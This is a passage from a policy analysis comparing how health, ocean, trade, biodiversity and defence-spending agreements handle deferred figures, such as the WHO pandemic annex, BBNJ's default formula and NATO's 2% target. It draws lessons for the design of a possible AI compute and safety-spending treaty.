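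The ozone fund has the rules that climate finance lacks, but they did not stop donors from cutting their new contributions in 2026. The rules do let anyone calculate what each donor owes, which is not possible for Germany's share of the $300 billion in climate finance.

Negotiators tend to postpone what they can't agree on, so a late decision is often a difficult one and would probably have produced a weak result earlier too. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of timing from that of the parties' willingness. The clearest evidence that timing mattered is that Russia won additional forest credits after the American withdrawal had made Russian ratification indispensable.

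## Deadlines, default amounts and unfinished annexes in health, ocean and biodiversity agreements

Donors lose little by leaving the counting rules for the $300 billion climate goal unsettled. Negotiators in other fields have tried to prevent such delays with clauses that impose a consequence for waiting or at least make something happen in the meantime. The table compares five of these clauses.

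| Agreement | Left for later | Clause | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines | States cannot sign until they have adopted an annex | The agreement never takes effect |
| Seabed mining rules, as revised in 1994 | What mining companies pay | Any state with a company ready to mine can start a two-year deadline | The regulator considers applications without finished rules |
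| High Seas Treaty, 2023 | How to share income from marine genetic resources | Developed parties pay by a formula | The formula stays |
| WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, 2022 | Wider limits on subsidies that lead to overfishing | Expiry four years after taking effect | The agreement ends, unless members decide otherwise |
| Cali Fund for genetic data, 2024 | Any duty on companies to pay | Suggested rates | Payment stays voluntary |

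### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign yet

In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, partly in response to the unequal supply of vaccines during COVID-19. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen are to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, companies are to share the vaccines, treatments and tests they make.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) already contains two percentages. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO rapid access to a share of its real-time production, "targeting 20%". It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the share for the WHO at affordable prices. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a fixed share was one of developing countries' main requests.

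A company that makes 1 billion doses during an emergency would donate 100 million and aim to hold another 100 million for the WHO to buy. The agreement allows flexibility on the second 100 million, depending on the company's nature and capacity, so only the donation is a firm minimum, like the one in the climate finance goal.

The annex has to define "affordable". The South Centre (2025), a think tank that developing countries set up, lists a proposal from Indonesia to define an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a reasonable margin. Indonesia left the maximum margin blank. If a dose costs 4 dollars to make, a 10 percent margin gives a price of 4.40 dollars and a 100 percent margin gives 8 dollars, a difference of 360 million dollars on 100 million doses.

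The annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) also has to define the base for the 20 percent, which applies only to manufacturers that sign contracts with the WHO. The number of doses therefore depends on how many sign. The agreement mentions annual payments in money but gives no amount, and it leaves open what companies owe in a health emergency that falls short of a pandemic. The list of pathogens is also unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a note in the draft still left open whether to exclude influenza viruses from one definition.

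Under Article 31, states can sign the agreement only after the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has adopted the annex. Sixty must then ratify it for it to take effect. The text contains no reason for the delay in signing, but Article 12 places sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing" and requires every part of the system to start at the same time. If states could sign first, a country might have to hand over samples before governments had agreed what it would get in return. Waiting also lets governments see the cost before they commit. Third World Network (2025) lists eleven countries that abstained when the Assembly adopted the agreement, and reports that some did so because the annex was unfinished.

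The Assembly told negotiators to finish the annex by May 2026. They missed that date and asked for another year, or for a special session if they finished sooner (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Rounds in July and September ended without consensus. On the first day of the November round, Cullinan (2026) reported that France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, was joining the leadership of the talks (*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). When that round closed on 13 November, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

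One of the hardest disputes is whether to allow anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developed countries want to allow it, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, nobody knows which company to ask for doses. Article 12 does not resolve the dispute, because it calls for both traceability and open access to data.

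Manufacturers benefit from delay because they owe nothing until the agreement is in force. If a pandemic began now, the Assembly's resolution would only urge governments to take voluntary measures. Developing countries go without the promised doses in the meantime, but they keep full control over their samples, and some seem in no hurry. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, reports that a few delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush, given the stakes involved".

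The rule on signing therefore protects each side from having to give first, but it puts little pressure on either to finish. It also delays articles that governments have already agreed on, including those on prevention and on a global supply network. The rule has so far failed to get the annex finished on time, and nobody can yet tell whether it will produce a fairer annex than a looser rule would have.

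Negotiators also have reason to be slow because the annex will be hard to change. An amendment needs consensus or, failing that, three-quarters of the votes. It then takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. The agreement has an easier procedure for technical annexes, much like the Vienna Convention's, but governments would probably not treat vaccine prices as a technical matter.

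The drafters of a compute treaty could copy the rule, so that states sign only after a panel has defined safety compute. States would then not have to commit to an unknown amount, but they also wouldn't have to report their compute before signing, so the panel would lack data. A better version might start the reporting duties at once and delay only the exchange that depends on the missing number.

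### Seabed mining, from fixed rates to principles

Governments first set payment amounts for deep-seabed mining and later removed them. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there and share the proceeds. Under an annex, a mining company could choose to pay either 5 percent of the value of its processed metals, rising to 12 percent after ten years of production, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.

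The United States and other industrial countries refused to accept the mining rules. In a 1994 agreement that changed how the Convention works, governments replaced the detailed rates with principles for setting new ones later. Payments must be fair to both the miner and the Authority, and the system should be simple. Rates must fall within the range for mining the same minerals on land.

The land-based benchmark gives negotiators more specific guidance than "fair" alone, although rates on land vary widely between countries. It also gives companies that have already spent years exploring the seabed some protection from hold-up.

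To fill the gap, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a financial model of a mine for the Authority. The mine would collect nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. A working group used the model to compare four kinds of payment: a fixed royalty on the value of the metal, a royalty that increases after the early years, a royalty plus a share of profit, and a royalty that rises with metal prices.

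A hypothetical mine shows how the systems differ. It has costs of 800 million dollars a year, and its sales depend on metal prices. The rates are also hypothetical, chosen so that each system raises the same amount in a normal year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Metal prices | Sales | Profit before payment | Royalty of 6% | Royalty of 2% plus 20% of profit | Royalty of 4%, 6% or 9%, rising with prices |
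|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 850 | 50 | 51 | 27 | 34 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| High | 1,500 | 700 | 90 | 170 | 135 |

Under the fixed royalty, the miner pays more than its whole profit in a bad year, and the Authority gets little of the gain in a good one. The profit share works better in both cases, but the Authority would have to audit the miner's costs, which a company can inflate, for example by overpaying its own shipping subsidiary. For a royalty, the Authority needs only the weight and metal content of the nodules and a price. Nodules have no established market, but they could be valued from the market prices of the metals in them. A royalty that rises later leaves the miner more money while it is repaying its loans.

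A cap on total AI compute is closer to a royalty, while a safety share is closer to a profit share because an auditor has to judge what counts as safety.

Under the 1994 agreement, if a state whose company wants to mine asks for the regulations, the Authority's Council must also finish them within two years. If the Council misses this deadline, it must still consider the company's application, and members disagree about whether it could then refuse. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made this request in 2021, and the two years ended in July 2023 without regulations. Members then aimed to finish in 2025, but their session that July also ended without agreed regulations or rates.

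Delay suits governments that oppose seabed mining, and more than thirty had called for a pause or a ban by mid-2025. It also suits countries that mine the same metals on land. The deadline was supposed to help supporters of mining by raising the prospect that mining would start without finished rules, and it did speed up the talks for a time. But the pressure was weak, partly because nobody was sure what would happen when the deadline passed. In April 2025 the company's Canadian parent instead applied for a permit from the United States, which never joined the Convention. A state that loses patience with talks on compute could similarly leave them and withhold its chips.

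### The High Seas Treaty's formula

The High Seas Treaty, formally the BBNJ Agreement, covers marine life in waters beyond any country's control. If a company earns money from an enzyme it finds in a deep-sea microbe, for example, the treaty requires countries to share the benefits fairly. Until the treaty's conference of the parties decides how to share the money, developed parties must pay into a special fund that helps developing states carry out the treaty (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2026). The 1985 Vienna talks had no default amount of this kind.

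Each developed party to the BBNJ treaty must make a yearly payment equal to 50 percent of its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget, according to *BBNJ treaty enters into force* (2026), by a centre at the University of New South Wales. This duty began when the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. Assessed contributions will follow the United Nations scale, with each party paying between 0.001 and 22 percent of the total.

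Suppose the budget is 10 million dollars and a developed party's share is 8 percent. It pays 800,000 dollars to the budget and another 400,000 to the special fund. If developed parties together pay 60 percent of the budget, the fund receives 3 million dollars a year.

The formula sets the payment at half of each party's assessed contribution, but the amount of that contribution is not yet known. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2025) points out that the fund's starting amount depends on the overall budget, which the conference has to adopt first. The conference has not yet met. Its first session is due in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027, a date that allAfrica's *Accord sur la «Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction»* confirmed a few weeks beforehand.

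The fund is also unfinished. At their last preparatory session, which ended in April 2026, delegates agreed to recommend a 35-member committee to write the fund's founding document. UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) gives the membership as 12 from developed states, 19 from developing states, and two each from Indigenous Peoples and local communities. The conference would consider the document only at its second session, so the fund may not operate for at least two more years. Delegates also left parts of the treaty's financial rules unresolved, including what happens to parties that fall behind on payments.

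Tying the default to the budget gives developed parties a reason to keep the budget small. In the example, each extra dollar spent on the secretariat costs them 60 cents in assessments and 30 cents for the special fund. The default amount also doesn't depend on the value of the genetic resources, which nobody can estimate well yet.

Who gains from delay depends on how much the final rules would raise. If they would raise 50 million dollars a year, companies and developed states do better under an interim formula that raises 3 million. If they would raise only 1 million, developing states have a reason to keep the formula. The conference can adopt benefit-sharing rules by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* reports 104 parties. If all of them voted, 27 could block a decision, five more than the 22 African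 parties.

Under the formula, developed states in principle owe something while the talks continue. It is too early to tell whether this brings a decision closer, and no money can reach a developing state before the fund exists. China has promised 3 million dollars to a separate voluntary fund as part of its bid to host the secretariat.

In a compute treaty, a default share would work better as a percentage of a figure that already exists, such as the total compute each party reported for the previous year. If the parties still had to agree on what the percentage applied to, a state could weaken the default by delaying that agreement, without objecting to the percentage itself.

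### An agreement that can end itself

In June 2022, after two decades of talks, World Trade Organization members adopted an agreement on fisheries subsidies. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing in unregulated parts of the high seas and, in most cases, for fishing overfished stocks. Members postponed rules on the broader subsidies, such as those for fuel and new boats, that let fleets grow too large.

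Under Article 12, the WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies ends if members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of its taking effect, unless the General Council decides otherwise. It took effect on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of members had accepted it, so the deadline is in September 2029, more than seven years after ministers adopted the text. Ministers tried and failed to agree on the wider rules in Abu Dhabi in early 2024, with India among those objecting.

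The clause puts pressure only on governments that value the existing rules. Suppose a government gains 3 from the current bans and would lose 2 from wider ones. Without the clause, it could refuse the wider rules and keep the 3. With the clause, refusing eventually leaves it with nothing, while accepting leaves it with 1, so it should accept. A government that would lose 5 from the wider rules still refuses, because accepting would leave it with minus 2. A government that dislikes the current bans gets rid of them by doing nothing.

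The General Council can extend the agreement, which makes the threat of a lapse less certain. Members normally decide by consensus, so one government could in theory block an extension. If most members expect an extension, they have less reason to compromise before 2029. Governments with large fishing subsidies gain from delay for now, because they can keep paying most of them. With almost three years left, it is too early to judge whether the clause will persuade them to compromise.

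A similar clause in an AI treaty could be dangerous. Suppose states agreed to cap training runs immediately and to set a safety share within four years, with the cap expiring if they failed. A state that believed it was winning the race for more capable systems would want the talks to fail, because that would free it from the cap. The clause would be safer if a less valuable benefit expired instead, such as shared access to a research fund.

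### Suggested rates for genetic data

Researchers store the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. In 2022 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed in principle that users should share the benefits, including through a global fund. They adopted the fund's details two years later in Cali, Colombia, and the Cali Fund began operating in February 2025.

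The UN biodiversity fund's rates for companies are 1 percent of yearly profit or 0.1 percent of turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*. A preparatory document mentioned the possibility of raising a billion dollars a year. By October 2026 the fund had received 7,085 dollars, all from three small European companies. Prozomix gave 5,000 dollars, E-BIOM 1,085 and TierraViva AI 1,000. Two others had pledged a further 3,571.

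A company whose profit is more than 10 percent of its turnover pays less if it chooses the turnover rate. With 1 billion dollars of turnover and 250 million of profit, it would pay 2.5 million on its profit but only 1 million on its turnover. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target* reports a calculation by Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid 756 million dollars on their 2025 results. One percent of their combined profit of about 161 billion would be 1.6 billion, so the calculation presumably assumes that most would choose the rate that cost them less.

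Even 756 million would be over 100,000 times what the fund has received. Companies have no duty to pay at the suggested rates. Governments may pass laws that encourage payment, but an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told The Straits Times that none had done so or was discussing it. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, said that without strong and consistent incentives a company may ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so".

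Companies give other reasons. Some want safeguards on how the fund spends their money, and some fear paying twice if national authorities do not recognise the fund's certificates. The drug industry's federation says the fund overlaps with existing laws and that companies do not use digital genetic data for every medicine. GSK told the Guardian that it would decide after learning more about how the fund works. These may be real obstacles, but waiting costs a company nothing, and one that wanted to delay could give the same reasons.

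Companies that use the data benefit from delay, and the suggested rates have not changed that. The rates do let critics put a figure on what each company has not paid. The $100 billion target did roughly the same for climate finance, but governments set that target for their own money. The biodiversity conference discussed the fund's future in Yerevan in October 2026.

The proposal that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety is also a suggested rate. A company that adopted it alone would give up far more than 0.1 percent of its turnover. Governments that wanted to start with a suggested share could make it a condition of something companies need, such as public contracts or access to subsidised data centres. Companies would then have a reason to ask for clear rules on what counts as safety spending, because they would lose money while the rules stayed vague.

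## Statistical studies of numerical spending pledges

The Cali Fund suggests rates to companies. Governments have also promised to spend set percentages themselves, and they named the figure when they made the promise. Their record gives some idea of what a figure set later by a panel could achieve. The table covers four of these government targets. GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of what a country produces in a year.

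| Target | Base | Common definition of the spending | Countries that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO defence spending, 2% (2014) | GDP | Yes | 3 of 27 in 2014, 7 of 29 in 2022, 28 of 31 in 2025 |
| Aid to poorer countries, 0.7% (1970) | National income | Yes, revised for loans from 2018 | 4 of about 30 donors in 2024 |
| African health spending, 15% (2001) | Government budget | Not in the pledge | A handful of about 55 in any year |
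| EU research spending, 3% (2002) | GDP | Yes | 4 or 5 of 27 in the early 2020s |

### Two percent for defence

In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's 28 members agreed that those spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence would halt any decline in that spending and "aim to move toward" 2 percent within a decade. The promise had no legal force and carried no penalty. In *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?* (2019), Blum and Potrafke think the 2 percent figure probably came from what candidate countries were spending when allies first discussed it in 2002.

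The allies did not have to negotiate a counting rule, because NATO has published its members' spending on a common definition since 1963. The definition covers what national governments pay for their armed forces, including pensions and failed research projects, but excludes civil defence. Spending on police and coast guards counts only in proportion to the units that have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. If 2,000 of a country's 10,000 armed police meet those tests, the country can count a fifth of the force's cost.

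Only five of the 27 members that Blum and Potrafke studied met the 2 percent target in 2018. Shephard's *Majority of NATO countries will reach the 2% of the GDP mark* (2024) lists eight members that NATO expected to miss it in 2024, the last year of the decade, so 23 of the 31 members with armed forces were expected to meet it. ICDS, an Estonian research centre, reports NATO estimates in *Defence Spending* (2026) that only Slovenia will fall short in 2026, at 1.61 percent.

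### Separating the pledge from the wars

Spending rose after NATO's 2 percent pledge, but most of the rise came much later. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, reports that European allies and Canada increased their spending after inflation by 33 percent between 2014 and 2022 (about 3.6 percent a year) and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025 (about 15 percent a year). The 2 percent figure was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the jump. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the obvious explanation, and American pressure is another. In 2023 NATO leaders made 2 percent a minimum rather than a figure to move toward, but they were responding to the same war.

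To isolate the pledge's effect, a researcher would need to compare NATO members with similar countries that faced the same threat but made no pledge. No member can serve as the comparison, because every member accepted the target. Sweden and Finland, which joined only after 2022, come closest, but both were already cooperating with the alliance. Countries also join NATO partly because they feel threatened, so members would probably have spent differently from non-members even without the 2 percent target. This self-selection problem affects any treaty that governments are free to decline.

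Blum and Potrafke therefore compare members with one another and with their own past. They use figures for 27 allies from 2010 to 2018 and measure how fast each country's defence spending grew as a share of GDP, so a rise from 1.00 to 1.05 percent of GDP counts as 5 percent growth. In their simplest calculation, countries that were below 2 percent and kept the same kind of government raised this growth rate by 9.8 percentage points after the summit. The estimate falls to 7.5 points when Blum and Potrafke account for recent wars, internal violence, elections, economic growth, debt and a border with Russia.

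Even the 7.5-point estimate overstates the pledge's effect. The comparison depends partly on the few countries already above 2 percent, including Greece and the United States, whose share had been falling since 2011. The border adjustment also counts Poland and Norway, but not Romania, as exposed to Russia, so the estimate still includes Romania's reaction to Crimea. Blum and Potrafke themselves attribute the increases in the Baltic states to Crimea rather than the target.

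### When the government changes

Their main finding is that the defence share of GDP grew more slowly after elections that moved the government further left or right. They score governments from 1 (right-wing) to 5 (left-wing) and call a move of two points or more a large change. Among countries spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence, the share grew on average by 6.1 percent a year where the government had not changed, 3.8 percent after a small change and 0.9 percent after a large one. At those rates, a country starting at 1.3 percent would reach the target in about 7, 12 and 48 years respectively.

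In the full statistical model, a large change lowered growth by between 3.7 and 4.8 points, while the effect of a small one could be due to chance. It made no difference whether the country moved left or right. Blum and Potrafke's explanation is that a new government's reputation suffers less because it is not breaking its own promise.

Only seven countries had a large change, and one of them, the United States, was above 2 percent anyway. Italy's and Spain's changes came in 2018, so the calculations that end in 2017 depend on Canada, Portugal, Croatia and Denmark. Croatia's share fell by more than a tenth in 2016. Canada's share grew faster on average after its government changed, contrary to the pattern. The finding is plausible, but four to six countries are too few to establish it firmly.

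Andrej Babiš, who returned as Czech prime minister after winning the 2025 election, blamed the previous government for missing NATO's 2 percent defense spending target in 2025, according to Topky's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* (2026). He also said the country was "certainly not" on the path to the newer 3.5 percent target (Arab News' *US NATO envoy says allies must 'pull weight' after Czech defense cut*).

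Staged pledges have the same weakness, since an expert process that takes four years will often report to ministers who did not sign the principle and may feel free to ignore it. But those ministers would have to vote on the number themselves, which would give them a promise of their own to keep. The decisions made every three years on the ozone fund work this way.

### Spending relabelled to reach the number

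DW lists ten allies that reported 2025 figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. This clustering just above 2 percent suggests that the target influenced governments, at least in how much they reported. Three of the ten turned out to be below 2 percent.

In February 2025 the Government of Slovenia (2025) expected to spend 1.53 percent of GDP on defence that year. It later reported 2.01 percent, with spending up 51 percent after inflation. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, wrote to the government in May 2026 that it had reached that figure largely by including projects outside the agreed definition, according to CE Report's *Mark Rutte accuses Slovenia of letting down NATO's collective security*. NATO's revised figure is 1.57 percent, close to the government's first estimate. The revision removes roughly €315 million of the €1.438 billion that Slovenia originally reported.

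NATO also cut the Czech figure for 2025 from 2.01 to 1.85 percent, and two former Czech ministers dispute the correction (Radio Prague's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026)). Albania's figure fell to 1.48 percent. Rutte called the three countries' total shortfall of 800 million dollars marginal beside the 571 billion that European allies and Canada spent.

The definition mattered because NATO officials enforced it. They queried the three countries' figures and asked for new ones, Reuters reported in *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026). They also pressed Albania to spend more by leaving its turn to host the next summit out of a draft declaration, according to Murray's *Albania NATO summit hangs in balance as US slams security 'free riders'* (2026). By July NATO expected Albania and the Czech Republic to pass 2 percent in 2026, though Bloomberg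 noted that NATO's report did not explain how.

Whether a country meets a spending target can depend on how spending is defined, even if no country misreports its spending. Blum and Potrafke repeated their analysis with data from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that counts military spending differently from NATO. By SIPRI's figures, Britain was below 2 percent and France above it in every year of the study. By NATO's figures, the reverse was true. Their conclusion about changes of government held with both sets of data.

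### Five percent in two parts

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies raised their spending target from 2 percent of GDP to 5 percent by 2035. In their declaration (NATO, 2025), they promised at least 3.5 percent for core defence, on the existing definition, and "up to 1.5%" for wider purposes such as protecting infrastructure, civil preparedness and the defence industry. They also promised yearly plans showing a credible path to the core figure, and will review the trajectory and balance of spending in 2029.

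The core figure has a better foundation than the old 2 percent. Rutte said it was based on the cost of the military capabilities that defence ministers had just agreed to provide (NATO, 2025). Governments had therefore agreed on the goal before the amount, as they do for the ozone fund.

The wider 1.5 percent comes with a list of examples but no counting rule. The Government of Slovenia (2025) welcomed the definition of eligible costs as "very flexible". Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said that any rise in his 2026 defence budget would go to projects with both civilian and military uses, "like roads and hospitals" (Agence Europe (2025)). Most of Italy's increase for 2026 will come from domestic security such as police duties, according to Reuters. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) says that 17 allies should meet the 1.5 percent guideline in 2026, nine years early, compared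 with five for the core 3.5 percent. Governments may already have been spending that much on roads and networks. ICDS points out that the official tables do not include the wider category, so outsiders cannot check this.

Two other points remain unclear. The first is how to count aid to Ukraine. Under the declaration, allies will include direct contributions to Ukraine's defence when they calculate their spending, but NATO's general definition, in a version updated in June 2026, excludes direct military aid to partner countries. The second is how much Spain will need to spend. In a letter to Spain's prime minister on 22 June, two days before the summit opened, Rutte (2025) confirmed that Spain could determine its own path and share of GDP. Spain says that 2.1 percent will be enough to provide its capabilities. Rutte said NATO was "absolutely convinced" that Spain would need 3.5 percent, and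 pointed to the regular reports and the 2029 review to settle the question (Janes).

### Aid, health and research

NATO's target appears to have the best record of any in the table. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called for richer countries to give at least 0.7 percent of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. According to the OECD, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met that target in 2024, and donors together gave about 0.33 percent. The United States never accepted the target. Countries that did accept it were probably already more willing to give, so comparing them with countries that did not would exaggerate the target's effect.

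Aid figures have been published yearly under a common definition for decades, but the definition has changed. Until 2017 the OECD counted the whole of a sufficiently cheap loan when the donor paid it out, and subtracted the repayments later. Since the 2018 figures it has counted only the part of the loan that amounts to a gift, and it no longer subtracts repayments. Under the old rule, a $100 million loan on terms that make $40 million of it a gift added $100 million at first and nothing once it was repaid. Under the new rule it adds $40 million permanently. The change raised total reported aid for 2018 by about 2.5 percent and Japan's by about 40 percent, without any donor giving more. Japan's figure rose so much because it lends a great deal and was receiving repayments on older loans.

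The new rule is also flawed. The OECD calculates the gift portion of a loan using interest rates of 6 to 9 percent, depending on how poor the borrower is, but rich governments can usually borrow for much less. A donor that borrows at 2 percent and lends at 2 percent loses nothing unless the borrower defaults, yet part of the loan counts as aid. The rule is still stricter than the OECD's treatment of climate loans, which count at face value.

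Outside shocks affect aid figures too. Germany first reached 0.7 percent in 2016, when about a quarter of its reported aid paid for refugees inside Germany. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015 and cut its aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, after the pandemic. The law did not prevent this because it only requires a minister who misses the target to explain why to Parliament.

African leaders from the organisation that became the African Union met in Abuja, Nigeria, in 2001 and promised to spend at least 15 percent of their "annual budget" on health. They did not say whether foreign aid that passes through the treasury counts. The share can also rise without any increase in health spending. If a government spends 12 of its 100 units on health and then cuts everything else until the budget is 80, it reaches 15 percent. Similarly, a recession can raise a NATO member's defence spending as a share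 of GDP even if the spending itself does not increase.

EU leaders agreed in Barcelona in 2002 that research spending should approach 3 percent of GDP by 2010, with two-thirds of it from business. Spending was about 1.8 percent of GDP at the time and about 2.2 percent two decades later. Governments had promised spending that they mostly did not control. States that signed an AI agreement on safety compute would be in the same position unless they also passed laws to bind companies, which own most of the chips.

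### Firm and flexible wording

Comparing how well states keep vague and precise promises is usually misleading, because negotiators tend to write vaguely about whatever they find hardest. If states neglect the vague parts, the cause may be the difficulty rather than the wording. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, largely avoid this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, which are non-binding standards for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor a government's conduct. States had almost no opportunity to dilute the Principles, so firm wording was less likely to be limited to the easy points.

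Linos and Pegram checked 22 safeguards for these institutions in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely. Authoritarian states either ignored the flexibly worded tasks or reduced their efforts on them, which suggests that a flexible clause can have no more effect than leaving the task out. Applying this to the Paris climate agreement, Linos sees a risk that states will concentrate on their firm duties to cut emissions and neglect the loosely worded ones on adaptation.

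An AI treaty with a firm cap on training compute and an "adequate" share for safety would run the same risk. The comparison is limited, because setting up a human rights office costs far less than moving a tenth of a country's compute, and the study compares firm wording with flexible wording, not a figure with no figure. NATO's wider category also complicates it. Governments filled that flexible part first instead of neglecting it, presumably because its spending counts towards the same 5 percent and costs them less. Negotiators who set one total for a strict category and a loose one should expect governments to fill the loose one first.

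Research on treaties in general is less encouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled 82 of the better quantitative studies across many fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not, and some did harm. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties. However, governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so self-selection may also affect this result.

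### What a definition and yearly reports add

The evidence that a numerical target raises spending on its own is weak. The Abuja target is the closest example of a target with nothing added, and few governments have met it. Adding a common definition and published reports did not bring most donors to 0.7 percent or most EU members to 3 percent. The definition and reports do make it possible to tell who missed and by how much, which nobody can do for the $100 billion in climate finance. They also allowed NATO staff to find about €315 million that Slovenia should not have counted.

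In the eight years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, NATO had a target of 2 percent of GDP, an agreed definition of defence spending and yearly reports, and the number of members meeting the target rose from three to seven. Since then, members have also faced a war nearby and an American government that has threatened to make its payments to NATO depend on what others spend. No study separates these influences. The bunching of reported figures just above 2 percent is the best sign that the target itself had some effect, because a threat from Russia would give a country no particular reason to stop at 2.01 percent.

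Drafters would first need to settle how to measure safety compute, then give a reviewer access to the records and the power to reject entries, as NATO's staff rejected entries from Slovenia. The reviewer would first check a company that promised 10 percent and reported 10.1.
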